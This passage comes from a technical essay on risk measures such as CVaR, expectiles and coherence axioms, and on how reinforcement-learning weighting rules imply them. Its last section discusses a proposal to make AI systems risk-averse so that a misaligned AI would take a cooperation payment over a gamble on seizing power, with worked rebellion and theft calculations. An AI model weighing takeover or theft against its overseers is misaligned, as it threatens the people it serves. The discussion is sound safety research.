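Gul's preferences satisfy betweenness, a weaker condition than independence. It requires that if two gambles are equally good, any random choice between them is just as good. CVaR violates betweenness, as the coin flip between two gambles worth −3 showed. Bellini and colleagues prove that betweenness leads to Gul's model if the chooser also respects dominance and values each gamble by its lowest expected utility over some set of probability distributions.

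They also give a simple way to measure k from choices. A chooser of this kind is indifferent between the midpoint of two utilities and a gamble that yields the higher one with probability k/(1 + k). At k = 19 that probability is 95%, which is why Risky was worth −3, the midpoint of −10 and 4. An engineer could use such choices to estimate a trained agent's k without seeing how the agent learned.

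Prioritized replay without full correction also satisfies betweenness. Its equivalent loss raises errors to the power p = 2 + a − ab, so the value that minimizes it is an L^p-quantile. L^p-quantiles satisfy betweenness and respect dominance, but unless p is 2 they are not worst-case expectations, which is why Bellini and colleagues use them as a counterexample. The learner is therefore consistent about mixtures but not cautious, and it chooses B and D.

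### Coherence

Another set of axioms comes from finance. In *Coherent Measures of Risk* (1999), Philippe Artzner, Freddy Delbaen, Jean-Marc Eber and David Heath proposed four conditions for measuring the risk of a portfolio. For a measure ρ of payoffs, where higher is better, they become:

- Monotonicity: if X pays at least as much as Y in every state of the world, then ρ(X) ≥ ρ(Y).
- Translation: adding a certain amount c to the payoff adds c to the value.
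- Scaling: multiplying the payoff by a positive number multiplies the value by the same number.
- Diversification: ρ(X + Y) ≥ ρ(X) + ρ(Y).

In the literature on losses the inequality in the last condition runs the other way, so economists call it subadditivity.

VaR breaks the diversification axiom. At α = 0.08, the VaR of a full stake in Risky is 4. If an investor splits the stake between two independent copies of Risky, the payoff is 4 with probability 0.9025, −3 with probability 0.095 and −10 with probability 0.0025. The VaR falls to −3, even though the probability of losing 10 drops from 0.05 to 0.0025. CVaR at the same level rises from −4.75 to −3.22.

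Under the entropic measure, a doubled stake is worth less than twice a single one, as in the example where Risky's payoffs were doubled. The measure therefore breaks both the scaling axiom and the diversification axiom, but it still favors spreading a fixed stake across separate risks.

CVaR, all other rank weights that never increase, and expectiles with k of at least 1 meet all four conditions. Prioritized replay breaks the diversification condition. With a = 0.6 and no correction, it values a gamble that pays 100 with probability 0.01 at 5.36. Splitting the stake between two independent copies of the gamble lowers the value to 4.05, so the rule favors putting the whole stake on one.

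A learner with a coherent objective can still miss some improvements. At α = 0.05, Risky's CVaR is −10 whether the good payoff is 4 or 4,000. CVaR never ranks a dominated gamble above the one that dominates it, but it may rank them equally. Adding a small weight on the mean fixes this, because outcomes at every rank then affect the objective. A trainer who keeps all the outcomes and counts the worst ones k times already includes that weight.

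Theories that reject independence still agree with expected utility in some cases. Wang and Zitikis (2020) note in *An Axiomatic Foundation for the Expected Shortfall* that comparing CVaR at every level is equivalent to second-order stochastic dominance, the standard test for whether all risk-averse expected-utility maximizers would prefer the same gamble. Safe has a higher CVaR than Risky only at levels below 0.35, so the theories can disagree about the test gamble.

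### Axioms that single out CVaR

Many risk measures are coherent, so coherence alone is no reason to prefer CVaR. Wang and Zitikis prove that, up to a choice of units, only CVaR satisfies their four axioms. Two of these are the familiar axioms of monotonicity and law invariance, the second of which requires that the value depend only on the probabilities of the payoffs.

The third axiom, prudence, requires that if a sequence of approximate models converges to the true gamble, the values of the approximations must not exceed the true value in the limit. The mean fails it. A gamble that pays n with probability 1/n and nothing otherwise has a mean of 1 for every n, yet as n grows it converges to a gamble that pays nothing.

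The fourth axiom, no reward for concentration, requires that there be some crisis event, for example a financial crash, such that if any two investments both have their worst outcomes in it, the value of holding both is the sum of their separate values. An investor who combines them therefore gets no credit for diversifying. The probability of the event turns out to be α.

VaR meets the first three axioms but not the fourth. Suppose two investments each lose 1 million in a crisis with a probability of 5%. Otherwise, the first loses a random amount U between 0 and 1 million, and the second loses 1 million minus U. At the 5% level, each has a VaR of −1 million. Together they lose 2 million in a crisis and exactly 1 million otherwise, so their combined VaR is also −1 million. An investor who holds both therefore gets a better VaR than the sum of the two, even though the assets collapse together.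 CVaR is −1 million for each and −2 million for both together.

Wang and Zitikis acknowledge that such concentration is uncommon in real data, but they found that in 2009 the largest daily losses of the S&P 500, NASDAQ and Dow Jones indices fell on the same 6 of 252 trading days. They argue that the axiom suits banking regulators, who have replaced VaR at the 1% level with CVaR at the 2.5% level.

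A trainer has less reason to accept the fourth axiom, which denies credit for combining investments that fail in the same crisis. Expectiles generally give that credit, yet they are coherent and easier to learn than CVaR. They withhold it when two gambles fall below their own expectiles in the same states, which depends on the gambles rather than on a fixed α. Han, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Risk Concentration and the Mean-Expected Shortfall Criterion*, call the axiom "arguably quite strong" because it requires the risks to add exactly. They replace it with a general aversion to concentration, which leads to functions of CVaR and the mean. Three standard axioms then narrow these to CVaR.

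*An axiomatic foundation for optimized certainty equivalents* (Blier-Wong, Lauzier and Van Oosten, 2026) derives both CVaR and the entropic measure from a common starting point. In its example, two institutions must each take one of two losses, and a coin flip decides who gets which. The flip adds risk, but the institutions can agree beforehand that whoever gets a particular loss will pay the other institution. The new axiom, fair-coin compensation, requires that the best such agreement remove all the added risk.

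An average of two CVaRs fails this condition. In one example, the first loss is 0 and the second is equally likely to be 0, 1 or 2. When risk is measured by CVaR over the worst half of outcomes, a transfer of 0.5 removes the added risk. When it is measured over the worst quarter, a transfer of 1 does. When it is measured by the average of the two, no transfer brings the institutions' combined extra risk below 1/6.

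Blier-Wong and colleagues combine the new axiom with monotonicity, strong risk aversion (never preferring a more spread-out gamble with the same mean) and the requirement that a guaranteed amount be valued at exactly that amount. Adding scaling leaves only blends of the mean and CVaR, which are the objectives a trainer gets by counting the worst fraction of outcomes k times. Adding prudence as well leaves only CVaR. Adding independence instead of scaling leaves only the entropic measure and the mean.

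Within this class, only a risk-neutral learner can satisfy both independence and scaling, so a trainer who wants caution has to give up one of them. The drawback of prudence is that it excludes exactly the mean–CVaR blends that respond to improvements above the tail.

### Axioms for robots

Majumdar and Pavone (2017) argue in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* that robots should follow such axioms. Hearing that a self-driving car does not crash on average would not reassure a passenger, while a car that planned only for the worst case would never drive at all. They measure a robot's risk by the deposit that an imagined certification agency would require from its owner to cover the robot's possible costs.

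One proposed set of axioms for robots consists of the four coherence conditions, law invariance, and comonotone additivity, which requires that when two costs always rise and fall together, the risk of their sum equals the sum of their risks. A risk measure satisfies all six exactly when it weights outcomes by rank and never gives a better outcome more weight than a worse one. Under these axioms, a robot could use CVaR but not an expectile.

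They illustrate the danger of ignoring the axioms with a common formula in robotics, the mean cost plus the variance. One controller has costs of 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability, and another has costs of 2, 2, 3 or 4 in the same situations. The first is never more expensive, yet the formula gives it a risk of 3.75 and the second 3.4375. VaR can fail more dramatically. In another example, it favors a controller with a 20% chance of a cost of 10 billion because one of its ordinary costs is 1.99 instead of 2. (Majumdar and Pavone's summary table is too harsh on the mean–variance formula in one respect. The formula does satisfy translation, since a fixed extra cost raises the mean and leaves the variance unchanged.)

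The argument is strongest for monotonicity, which matters whatever the robot is doing. Scaling requires a company to treat a gamble with a thousand times the stakes just as it treats the original, even if the larger loss would bankrupt it. Majumdar and Pavone justify scaling by saying that it only changes the units of cost, but consistency under a change of units is a weaker requirement, which an entropic chooser can meet by converting β to match.

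Whether the diversification axioms make sense also depends on the task. Majumdar and Pavone give the example of a humanoid robot with one penalty for leaning and another for looking away from a target. The robot can't perform the two tasks separately, so it is unclear what comparing their individual risks would mean. The axioms also assume that costs are in money, whereas many reward functions in machine learning are points chosen to guide training.

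### The case for independence

Leonard Savage, a statistician who defended expected utility, at first preferred A and D himself. He changed his mind after picturing the gambles as draws from 100 numbered tickets. For tickets 12 to 100, A and B pay the same, and so do C and D. For tickets 1 to 11, the choice between A and B is identical to the choice between C and D. Savage's sure-thing principle, a version of independence, requires the chooser to ignore tickets on which both options pay the same, so only tickets 1 to 11 matter.

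Critics of the principle reply that the other tickets affect how much is at stake, because the chooser is certain to become a millionaire with A but will probably win nothing anyway with C.

Defenders of independence therefore try to show that breaking it leaves the chooser worse off by the chooser's own standards. They can turn the reversal described earlier, in which a CVaR maximizer plans to take Risky but switches to Safe, into a sure loss. Suppose the agent maximizes CVaR at α = 0.1, recalculated at each step, and will receive 50 with probability 0.9 and Safe's payoff of 2 otherwise.

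A trader first offers to replace Safe with Risky for a fee of 0.5. The branch with the gamble makes up the worst tenth of outcomes, so accepting raises the agent's CVaR from 2 to 3.3 − 0.5 = 2.8. If that branch occurs, the trader offers to change Risky back to Safe for another 0.5. Keeping Risky now has a CVaR of −3.5, and switching gives a certain 1, so the agent pays again. It ends with 1 instead of 2 if the branch occurs, and 49.5 instead of 50 if it doesn't. The agent loses money in both cases, even though each trade raised its CVaR when it was offered.

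An agent that foresees the second trade will refuse the first. But it will still pay 0.5 for a contract that gives it Risky and forbids any later change, because the contract also has a CVaR of 2.8. It needs to pay only because it would otherwise switch away from Risky later. For the same reason, it may avoid free information. If it chooses Risky before learning which branch has occurred, its CVaR is 3.3. If it learns the branch first, it chooses Safe, and its CVaR is 2. An expected-utility maximizer never expects to do worse by getting free information before it chooses.

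These arguments apply to learners that recalculate CVaR at every step, as many distributional learners do. A policy trained on whole episodes carries out its plan and pays neither fee. However, its choice at the gamble depends on the 50 it might have received but did not. Majumdar and Pavone reject this dependence because they hold that a robot should ignore scenarios it knows can no longer occur. They recommend nested risk instead.

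A nested learner has no reversals, but it breaks the reduction principle, the condition that preferences depend only on the probabilities of the final outcomes. At α = 0.1, a gamble with a 90% chance of 50 and a 10% chance of Risky has a CVaR of 3.3 if all the uncertainty resolves at once. If the agent first learns whether it faces Risky, the nested value is −3, though the final probabilities are the same. *Reconsiderations in the foundations of decision under uncertainty* (1987) suggests that the dispute between Allais and Savage can be recast as a dispute about transitivity and the reduction principle.

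### Buchak's defense and her critics

The philosopher Lara Buchak argues in *Risk and Rationality* (2013) that expected utility leaves out a legitimate part of practical reasoning. Besides deciding how much it values each outcome and how likely each one is, an agent must decide how to pursue its ends, such as whether to secure a good minimum or accept a worse one for a chance at something better. Only one outcome will happen, so in Buchak's view the agent need not care about the average over all of them.

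Her theory, risk-weighted expected utility, starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the probability of getting at least that much. For two outcomes it is

u(worse) + r(p) · [u(better) − u(worse)]

where p is the probability of the better outcome. Buchak often uses r(p) = p². With payoffs as utilities, this values Risky at −10 + 0.9025 × 14, or about 2.64. A learner that draws two payoffs at a time and learns only from the worse one arrives at the same value, since both draws are good with probability p². That training rule therefore maximizes a version of Buchak's theory.

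With r(p) = p², the theory can explain the Allais choices without extreme assumptions. An agent prefers A to B if it values the extra four million at less than 1.99 times the first million, and D to C if it values the extra four million at more than 0.21 times the first. An agent whose utility is the square root of its winnings, for example, makes both choices, because it values the extra four million at 1.24 times the first.

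R. A. Briggs objects in *Costs of Abandoning the Sure-Thing Principle* (2015) that such preferences can lead an agent to adopt a plan when another available plan is better in every state. The paid contract for Risky is an example, because the agent would do better to keep the fee and take Risky anyway. A defender of Buchak can reply that this better plan was not available to an agent that knew it would change its mind. That reply is less convincing for a machine, because an engineer can often build a policy that sticks to its plan.

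Johanna Thoma and Jonathan Weisberg raise a different problem in *Risk Writ Large* (2017). Life after winning a million is still uncertain, so the win is not a final outcome. Buchak's theory applies to the agent's whole situation, so it should include that uncertainty. They find that on one natural way of including it, the version of the theory in her book becomes risk-seeking in the Allais problem, and the example that motivated the theory no longer supports it.

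Background risk can change the learner's choice in the test gamble in the same way. Suppose the learner also receives an independent reward that is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 20. At α = 0.1, the CVaR of the total is about −33.1 with Safe and −32.3 with Risky, so the learner takes Risky, whereas it would take Safe without the extra reward. An expected-utility maximizer with exponential utility would not change its choice, because an independent reward adds the same amount to the value of both options. Engineers who weight outcomes by rank therefore have to decide which rewards count as part of the same gamble, and that decision can determine how cautious the system is.

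Richard Pettigrew argued in 2015 that expected utility can accommodate Buchak's preferences if the description of each outcome includes the risk the agent took to get it. Winning nothing after turning down a certain million would then be worse than winning nothing in gamble D. This preserves the independence axiom but makes it a weaker test, because describing outcomes finely enough can make almost any choice consistent with it. For a learner, this approach would mean making the reward depend on features of the gamble.

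### Rules, objectives and axioms

The table applies to a single choice and does not account for sampling error. "Weak" dominance means that the learner never prefers a dominated gamble to the one that dominates it, but may be indifferent between them.

| Weighting rule | Objective | Independence or its substitute | Dominance | Coherence conditions broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any sampling with full importance correction | Mean | Independence | Kept | None |
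| Gradient weights that grow exponentially with the loss | Entropic measure | Independence | Kept | Scaling, diversification |
| Only the worst fraction α | CVaR | Dual independence | Weak | None |
| Worst fraction α counted k times | Blend of mean and CVaR | Dual independence | Kept | None |
| Steps that depend only on the error's sign | VaR | Dual independence | Weak | Diversification |
| Exponential weights on payoffs, normalized | Exponentially weighted average | Chew's adjusted mixtures | Broken | Monotonicity, scaling, diversification |
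| Larger steps after negative errors | Expectile | Betweenness | Kept | None |
| Prioritized replay without full correction | L^p-quantile | Betweenness | Kept | Diversification |
| Szlak and Shamir's biased replay | Mean under altered probabilities | None, since the value depends on other actions | Broken | Monotonicity, scaling, diversification |

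## Telling justified caution from arbitrary pessimism

A learner that counts each −10 about 3.17 times values Risky at 2, the same as Safe. It may have the odds right, at 5%, and give the loss extra importance. Or it may be neutral about risk and overestimate the chance of −10 as 14.3%, which would make Risky worth 2 on average. The arithmetic is the same in both cases. Giving the loss extra importance is reasonable if that suits the people who bear the consequences, but the 14.3% estimate is reasonable only if the evidence supports it.

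### Preference or false belief

One way to tell the two apart is to announce the odds. A risk-neutral chooser who learns that the accident rate is 5% will switch to Risky, while a risk-averse one may still refuse.

Data should have the same effect as an announcement. Suppose a risk-neutral chooser starts with a belief equivalent to having seen twenty plays of Risky, ten of which paid −10. It values Risky at −3, which is also the CVaR at α = 0.1. If it then observes plays in which −10 occurs at its natural rate, its estimate passes 2 after about 77 plays and reaches 3.18 after a thousand. A learner that weights outcomes by rank stays at −3 however many plays it sees. Anyone who defends fixed training weights as a belief has to explain why data should never change that belief.

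Another test is to compare the values a chooser assigns to the two sides of a bet. The reverse of Risky pays −4 whenever Risky pays 4, and 10 whenever Risky pays −10. For a risk-neutral chooser with any single belief about the accident rate, the two values sum to zero. CVaR at α = 0.1 values Risky at −3 and its reverse at −4, which sum to −7. It gives the accident half the weight when the accident is the bad outcome and none when it is the good one, so the weights depend on which side of the bet is being valued.

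A chooser who truly believed in a 50% accident rate would value the reverse bet at 3 and take it, although it loses 3.3 per play on average. Trainers can create this kind of false belief by oversampling an event, such as a storm, regardless of the learner's payoff in it. The learner then becomes too cautious about options that do badly in storms and too eager for options that do well in them.

A system's choices alone may not show whether its caution is justified or arbitrary. Nehring (2016) argues that we cannot formally infer the psychology behind behavior from purely behavioral data. Engineers can also inspect how a system learned, but the training code shows only how they weighted the training experience, not whether they had a reason for weighting it that way.

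### Timid mice

Persistent caution is weak evidence of a preference, because a chooser that refuses Risky may never see another outcome from it. Shen and Dayan (2025) met this problem in *Individual differences in tail risk sensitive exploration using Bayes-adaptive Markov decision processes*, when they modeled 26 mice exploring an arena that contained an unfamiliar object. No predator ever appeared. At first, all the mice approached the object warily, with their tails behind them. Twelve brave and five intermediate mice later approached it more confidently, but nine timid ones never did.

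In the model, each mouse starts with a belief about how the danger of attack grows as it stays near the object. It revises this belief after every safe visit and chooses its actions using nested CVaR at risk level α. The fits gave timid mice a low α and a pessimistic belief that was slow to change. But a lower α with a more optimistic belief explained the same behavior, and the fits showed this correlation between α and the belief in every animal.

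The researchers then removed each component in turn. A risk-neutral model in which only the initial beliefs varied fitted the whole range of behavior as well as the full model. A model in which only α varied did not, because changing α alone cannot make a mouse relaxed about medium visits but afraid of long ones. This doesn't establish that mice are risk-neutral, because the beliefs had six adjustable parameters and risk aversion had one, so the beliefs had more freedom to fit the data.

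A timid mouse keeps its visits to an object too short to discover that longer ones are safe. Shen and Dayan call this self-censoring, and their model predicts that forcing such mice to stay near the object would make them approach it confidently sooner. Once a mouse has learned how dangerous the object is, any remaining caution must come from risk aversion.

Experiments with people can avoid self-censoring by showing participants the outcome of the option they rejected. Lin and Dolan (2024), in *Decision-Making, Pro-variance Biases and Mood-Related Traits*, had participants choose between two decks of cards and then showed them a card from each. Some pairs had equal means but different spreads. In the best model, people learned each deck's distribution by Bayes' rule and applied CVaR only when choosing. This model's risk parameter tracked participants' preference for the wider deck better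 than other models' parameters did, including unequal learning rates for good and bad surprises. Participants made only thirty choices per pair, so their initial beliefs may still have affected the results.

### Weights as insurance against a wrong model

A designer may know the frequencies in the training data but doubt that they will hold in use. Extra weight on bad outcomes then works like insurance. A learner that takes Safe gives up an average of 1.3 per play if the training frequencies hold, but Safe has the higher average payoff if the true accident rate is above one in seven.

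The standard theory of choice under unknown odds dates from 1989. Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, proved that a chooser satisfies five axioms exactly when it ranks each option f by

J(f) = min over P in C of E_P[u(f)]

where u is a utility function and C is a set of probability distributions. The chooser values an option at its lowest expected utility over the set. A sixth axiom, that the chooser is not indifferent between all options, makes C unique.

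Two of the axioms replace independence, and an urn with red and black balls in unknown proportions illustrates both. Suppose C contains every share of red from 30% to 70%, and utility is money. A $100 bet on either color is worth $30. If a fair coin decides which bet the chooser holds, the chance of winning is 50% whatever the urn contains, so the mixture is worth $50. The uncertainty-aversion axiom requires that mixing two equally good options never makes the chooser worse off. Certainty-independence keeps the independence condition only for mixtures with a constant payoff, which cannot hedge anything.

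CVaR has this form when utility is the payoff itself and C contains every distribution that raises no outcome's probability by more than a factor of 1/α. But the decision-maker in Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory maximizes ordinary expected utility when the odds are known. The theory can therefore justify using CVaR when the odds are uncertain, but not for a gamble with known odds, such as a fair coin toss.

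When α is used as insurance, its value reflects an assumption about how much more common events could be in use than in training. At α = 0.1, the designer assumes that any event in the training data could be ten times as common in use. A designer who thinks the accident rate could at most double should set α at 0.5, where Risky is worth 2.6 and the learner chooses it.

The cap describes most people's doubts only crudely. It does not depend on how much data there is, although 1,000 accidents in 20,000 plays put the rate between about 4.7% and 5.3% if conditions stay the same. It also leaves out hazards that never occurred in training. Reweighting can only multiply their frequency of zero, so a learner that has never seen a payoff of −1,000 gets no protection from it at any α.

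Maxmin choosers also ignore how likely each distribution is. Suppose the accident rate in use will be either 5% or 30%. At 30%, Risky's mean is −0.2 and Safe is better by 2.2. For a designer who cares about the average, Safe is the better choice only if the 30% rate has a probability above 37%. If the designer can estimate that probability, they can choose by averaging over the two cases instead of assuming the worst one.

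### Chance and ignorance

Uncertainty about the odds calls for different behavior than randomness with known odds. Suppose two machines each offer Risky's payoffs. The first pays −10 on a random 5% of plays and 4 otherwise. The second comes from a factory where one machine in twenty is broken, and a broken machine always pays −10 while a sound one always pays 4. The two machines offer the same gamble on a single play but different gambles over a hundred plays.

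| Policy over 100 plays | Mean total | CVaR of total at α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | 200 | 200 |
| Always Risky, random failures | 330 | 273 |
| Always Risky, possibly broken machine | 330 | −300 |
| Risky, then Safe after a −10, possibly broken machine | 389 | 294 |

Random failures average out over many plays, but ignorance about the machine does not. Since one play removes that ignorance, the best policy is to try the machine once. A learner that simply overweights the −10 outcome might never try it.

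A similar problem arises for robots that train in simulation, because nobody knows the real robot's exact physical properties. *EPOpt* (Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues, 2016) trains a policy on many simulators with randomly varied properties. Its stated objective is the average return on the worst fraction α of simulators. Averaging within each simulator removes the effect of chance, so this objective is averse only to uncertainty about the robot's properties.

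Their algorithm differs slightly from the stated objective. It runs one episode in each of 240 simulators and trains on the worst episodes, which may come from a bad simulator or from bad luck in a good one. If every simulator contained the same test gamble, Risky would score 3.3 on the stated objective and −3 under the algorithm at α = 0.1. The algorithm would favor Safe even though the simulators would be identical. Rajeswaran and colleagues attribute the variation within one simulator in the robot tests to different starting positions, so luck may have mattered less there.

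The experiments tested the method on a simulated one-legged hopper, varying its mass, joint properties and ground friction. The table gives returns over a grid of test conditions.

| Training | Mean return | 10th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| One simulator with average properties | 1,710 | 414 |
| All episodes from varied simulators | 3,224 | 1,354 |
| Worst tenth of episodes | 3,063 | 2,848 |
| Worst twentieth of episodes | 2,889 | 2,633 |

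Simply varying the simulators produced most of the improvement in the mean. Training on the worst tenth then doubled the 10th percentile but lowered the mean by 5%. Narrowing this to the worst twentieth lowered both the 10th percentile and the mean, so there was little reason for the extra caution.

EPOpt can also revise the probability it assigns to each simulator after each trial on the target robot. In a test where the target was far from the initial guesses, it found a good policy after 11 trials, while learning without a simulator would have taken more than 20,000. As the range of plausible simulators narrows, the worst tenth becomes more like the rest, which reduces the part of the policy's caution that came from uncertainty about the robot.

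### Penalties that follow from the data

Offline reinforcement learning ties caution to evidence more directly. The learner has a fixed set of records and cannot collect more, so an action with few records may look good by luck. Suppose each reward is an action's true mean plus normal noise with a variance of 1. The data contain one record for each of 100 actions with a mean of 0, and 10,000 records for an action with a mean of 1. The highest reward among the 100 poor actions will typically be about 2.5, so a learner that picks the action with the highest average reward will usually pick a poor one.

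In *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, Jin, Yang and Wang (2020) subtract a penalty Γ from each estimate. The penalty must be large enough that, with high probability, every estimate is within Γ of the true value. In the example, a penalty of 4/√n for an action with n records meets this condition with probability above 99%. It lowers the good action's estimate to about 0.96 and the luckiest poor action's to about −1.5, so the learner chooses the good action.

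Jin and colleagues prove that the resulting policy falls short of the best one by at most

2 · Σ_h E[Γ_h(s_h, a_h)]

where h runs over the steps and the average covers the states and actions that the best policy would visit. A single step shows why. Let a* be the best action and let â be the action with the highest penalized estimate. The true value of â is at least its penalized estimate, which is at least that of a*. And the penalized estimate of a* is at most 2Γ(a*) below its true value, once for the error and once for the penalty. The quality of the records for other actions drops out. In the example the learner can lose at most 0.08, however poor its data about the other 100 actions.

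If the data cover the best policy's path well, the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, where K is the number of recorded episodes. The objective is still the mean, and the caution disappears as the evidence improves. If the penalty is two standard errors and outcomes of −10 appear at their natural rate, a learner that knows Safe's value would prefer Risky after about 23 recorded plays.

The size of the penalty still requires judgment. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) calls penalties overly pessimistic if they depend only on the range of possible returns and the number of records, and favors penalties that use the estimated variance. If the range of 14 replaced the standard deviation in the example, the learner would need about 464 plays to accept Risky. But about 31% of samples of 23 plays contain no −10, so their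 estimated variance is zero. A variance-based penalty therefore also needs a term for outcomes the sample may have missed.

### Extreme outcomes and limited computation

In 2018, Falk Lieder, Thomas Griffiths and Ming Hsu defended the oversampling of extremes on other grounds. They argued that a person who can imagine only a few outcomes before choosing should imagine the extreme ones more often than they occur, because those matter most to the decision, and then apply an importance correction.

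For Risky, sampling each outcome in proportion to its probability times its distance from the mean produces −10 and 4 equally often. If the chooser corrects for this with importance weights rescaled to sum to one, the average estimate is −3 from one imagined outcome, 0.15 from two and 2.69 from five, and it approaches 3.3 as more outcomes are imagined. Someone with little time to think would therefore look risk-averse without having a risk-averse preference. The same method makes people overvalue rare jackpots, so it justifies attention to both extreme losses and extreme gains. It does not justify leaving out the importance weights, especially in a machine that can draw thousands of samples.

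### Where α comes from

Every cautious method requires its designer to specify something. Mahajan and Seymour list a degree of pessimism for worst-case value learning, a set of possible environments for robust planning, and a measurable cost and a budget for methods with safety constraints. CVaR requires a tail level. If designers explain why they chose a number, others can check whether the explanation supports it.

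Sometimes caution is justified because the reward understates the harm. If an accident should count as −36 instead of −10, Risky and Safe have the same expected reward, since 0.95 × 4 − 0.05 × 36 = 2. A designer who believes the harm is greater than that should choose Safe, and can lower the accident's reward to match without changing any frequencies.

A stated change in conditions can also determine the weight. If the data come from summer and the accident rate triples in winter, Risky's winter mean is 1.9 and Safe is better. Counting each −10 about 3.35 times reproduces the winter rate. The reweighted estimate is therefore the correct forecast for winter, and an importance correction back to summer frequencies would make it wrong.

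Regulators may impose a level of caution, as they do for banks, which makes institutions comparable but doesn't adapt the level to each institution's evidence. Designers also tune the level on a benchmark. A tail fraction of a tenth worked well for the hopper, but that doesn't justify using it for a car or a trading program. The exponent in prioritized replay is even less justified as a level of caution, because its designers chose it for fast learning on Atari games and nobody deliberately chose the aversion to rare disasters it implies.

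An engineer can check some weights against the agent's behavior. One pessimistic form of Q-learning, which Mahajan and Seymour review, values the next state as a weighted average of the values of its best and worst actions. If those values are 2 and −10 and the worst has a weight of 0.2, the state is worth −0.4. That is accurate for an agent that takes its worst action by mistake a fifth of the time, but an agent that never does so would be underestimating its own competence. Psychologists have used this model to explain how anxiety can spread to situations far from any threat.

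### Estimates that people read as forecasts

When an unjustified weight makes the learner refuse Risky, the learner loses 1.3 per play on average. The weight can also mislead people who use the learner's values or weights for other purposes. If the learner's value for Risky is 2, a manager who plans for 1,000 plays will budget for 2,000 and receive about 3,300. A safety team that reads the weights as probabilities will expect 143 accidents in those plays and see about 50, and may wrongly conclude that a new safety measure has worked.

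Caution can also be applied twice. Suppose a second program subtracts a margin of 1 from the estimate for every uncertain option and compares the result with a certain 1.5. It rejects Risky if it starts from the reweighted estimate (2 − 1 = 1), but would accept it if it started from the unweighted one (3.3 − 1 = 2.3). Designers can avoid both problems by keeping an unweighted estimate for forecasts and applying the risk measure only when the system chooses.

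Putting extra weight on the worst episodes also magnifies the effect of mistakes about which episodes were bad. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) studies a learner that infers rewards from human comparisons, some of them reversed by an adversary. The paper's bound on the learner's total loss over K episodes has one term that grows with √(K/α) and another that grows with C/α, where C is the maximum number of reversed comparisons. Reducing α from 1 to 0.1 multiplies the first term by about 3.2 and the second by 10.

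### Whose attitude to risk

Even when a preference is clear, we need to know whose it is. In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* (2022), the philosopher Johanna Thoma asks on whose behalf an artificial agent acts, and calls this the moral proxy problem. Thoma argues that the answer determines whether the agent should be risk-averse.

If a self-driving car stands in for its user, it should follow people's considered judgments about such situations. These are often risk-averse, which Thoma holds is not always irrational or immoral. The car should therefore be similarly cautious or let users set its level of caution. If the car stands in for its designer or a regulator, each choice is one of many. Thoma argues that each should then be risk-neutral, because that almost certainly gives better results overall.

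The test gamble shows why the second argument is strong. If 100,000 cars each face it once and their accidents are independent, choosing Risky gives a total of 330,000, give or take about 1,000, against 200,000 for Safe. But Thoma restricts the analysis to agents that can assign precise probabilities to outcomes. Cars that run the same software may also share the same flaw. If there is a 5% chance that all of them fail together, there is a 5% chance that the total is −1,000,000, and adding more cars does not reduce that chance. A regulator therefore has reason to be risk-neutral about independent accidents but cautious about failures that many cars share.

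Thoma considers two reasons to side with users. It seems unfair to hold them responsible for choices that make sense only from the designer's position, and governments and companies should perhaps not impose one view where reasonable people disagree. But if each owner picks a selfish setting, all of them may end up worse off than under a mandatory, more altruistic one. Rethink Priorities' *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* draws a related distinction between an agent that acts as its user's proxy and an off-the-shelf tool.

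### Training AI agents to be risk-averse

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes making AI systems risk-averse to protect everyone else if the systems turn out to pursue goals their developers did not intend. Such a system might try to seize power because it has little to lose. If it is sufficiently risk-averse about resources, it could prefer a small, reliable payment for cooperating to a gamble on taking over.

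The proposed utility of wealth w is 1 − exp(−βw), with β = 0.01 per dollar as the main example. Suppose a rebellion has a 50% chance of success and the system thinks there is a 51% chance that humans will honor a promised payment. Utility can never exceed 1, so the rebellion's expected utility is at most 0.5, however large the prize. A total payment of $394, or about ten cents a day, is enough to make cooperation better.

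Forethought prefers this utility function to rank-based weights, and the example shows one reason. With rank-based weights, the value of a gamble scales with its payoffs. A chooser that weights outcomes as if it got the worse of two draws values rebellion at a quarter of the prize and cooperation at 26% of the payment, so the payment would have to be about 96% as large as the prize for it to cooperate. CVaR at α = 0.1 is zero for both options, so it gives no reason to cooperate.

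The caution must also come from the system's preferences. A system that held back only because it overestimated the chance of failure would lose that restraint as it learned more. And deterrence fails if a system correctly believes it is more likely to win than to be paid.

Too much risk aversion is dangerous too, because it can make a system prefer a near-certain theft to a less certain but much larger payment for cooperating. Given a choice between a 99% chance of stealing $10 and a 51% chance of being paid $394, the example system cooperates, but it would steal if its risk-aversion parameter β were above about 0.07. Risk aversion could also make a system less useful for ambitious projects that require large, uncertain investments, though Forethought points out that employers already get useful work from people who are risk-averse about money and do not fully share their goals.

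It is also uncertain whether training would instill the right preference. Developers can feasibly train on gambles with low stakes, but the protection has to hold when the stakes are astronomically high. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues, 2026) investigates this gap by using several methods to make the language model Qwen3-8B choose cautiously when the stakes are low.

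Choosers with very different preferences can make the same low-stakes choices. The exponential chooser with β = 0.01 takes a certain $40 over an even chance of $100 or nothing, and so does the rank-based chooser, which acts as if it got the worse of two draws. But the first would accept $394 to cooperate, while the second would rebel. Dividing the stakes by 100 reveals the difference, because the exponential chooser then takes an even chance of a dollar over a certain 40 cents, while the rank-based chooser still takes the certain amount.
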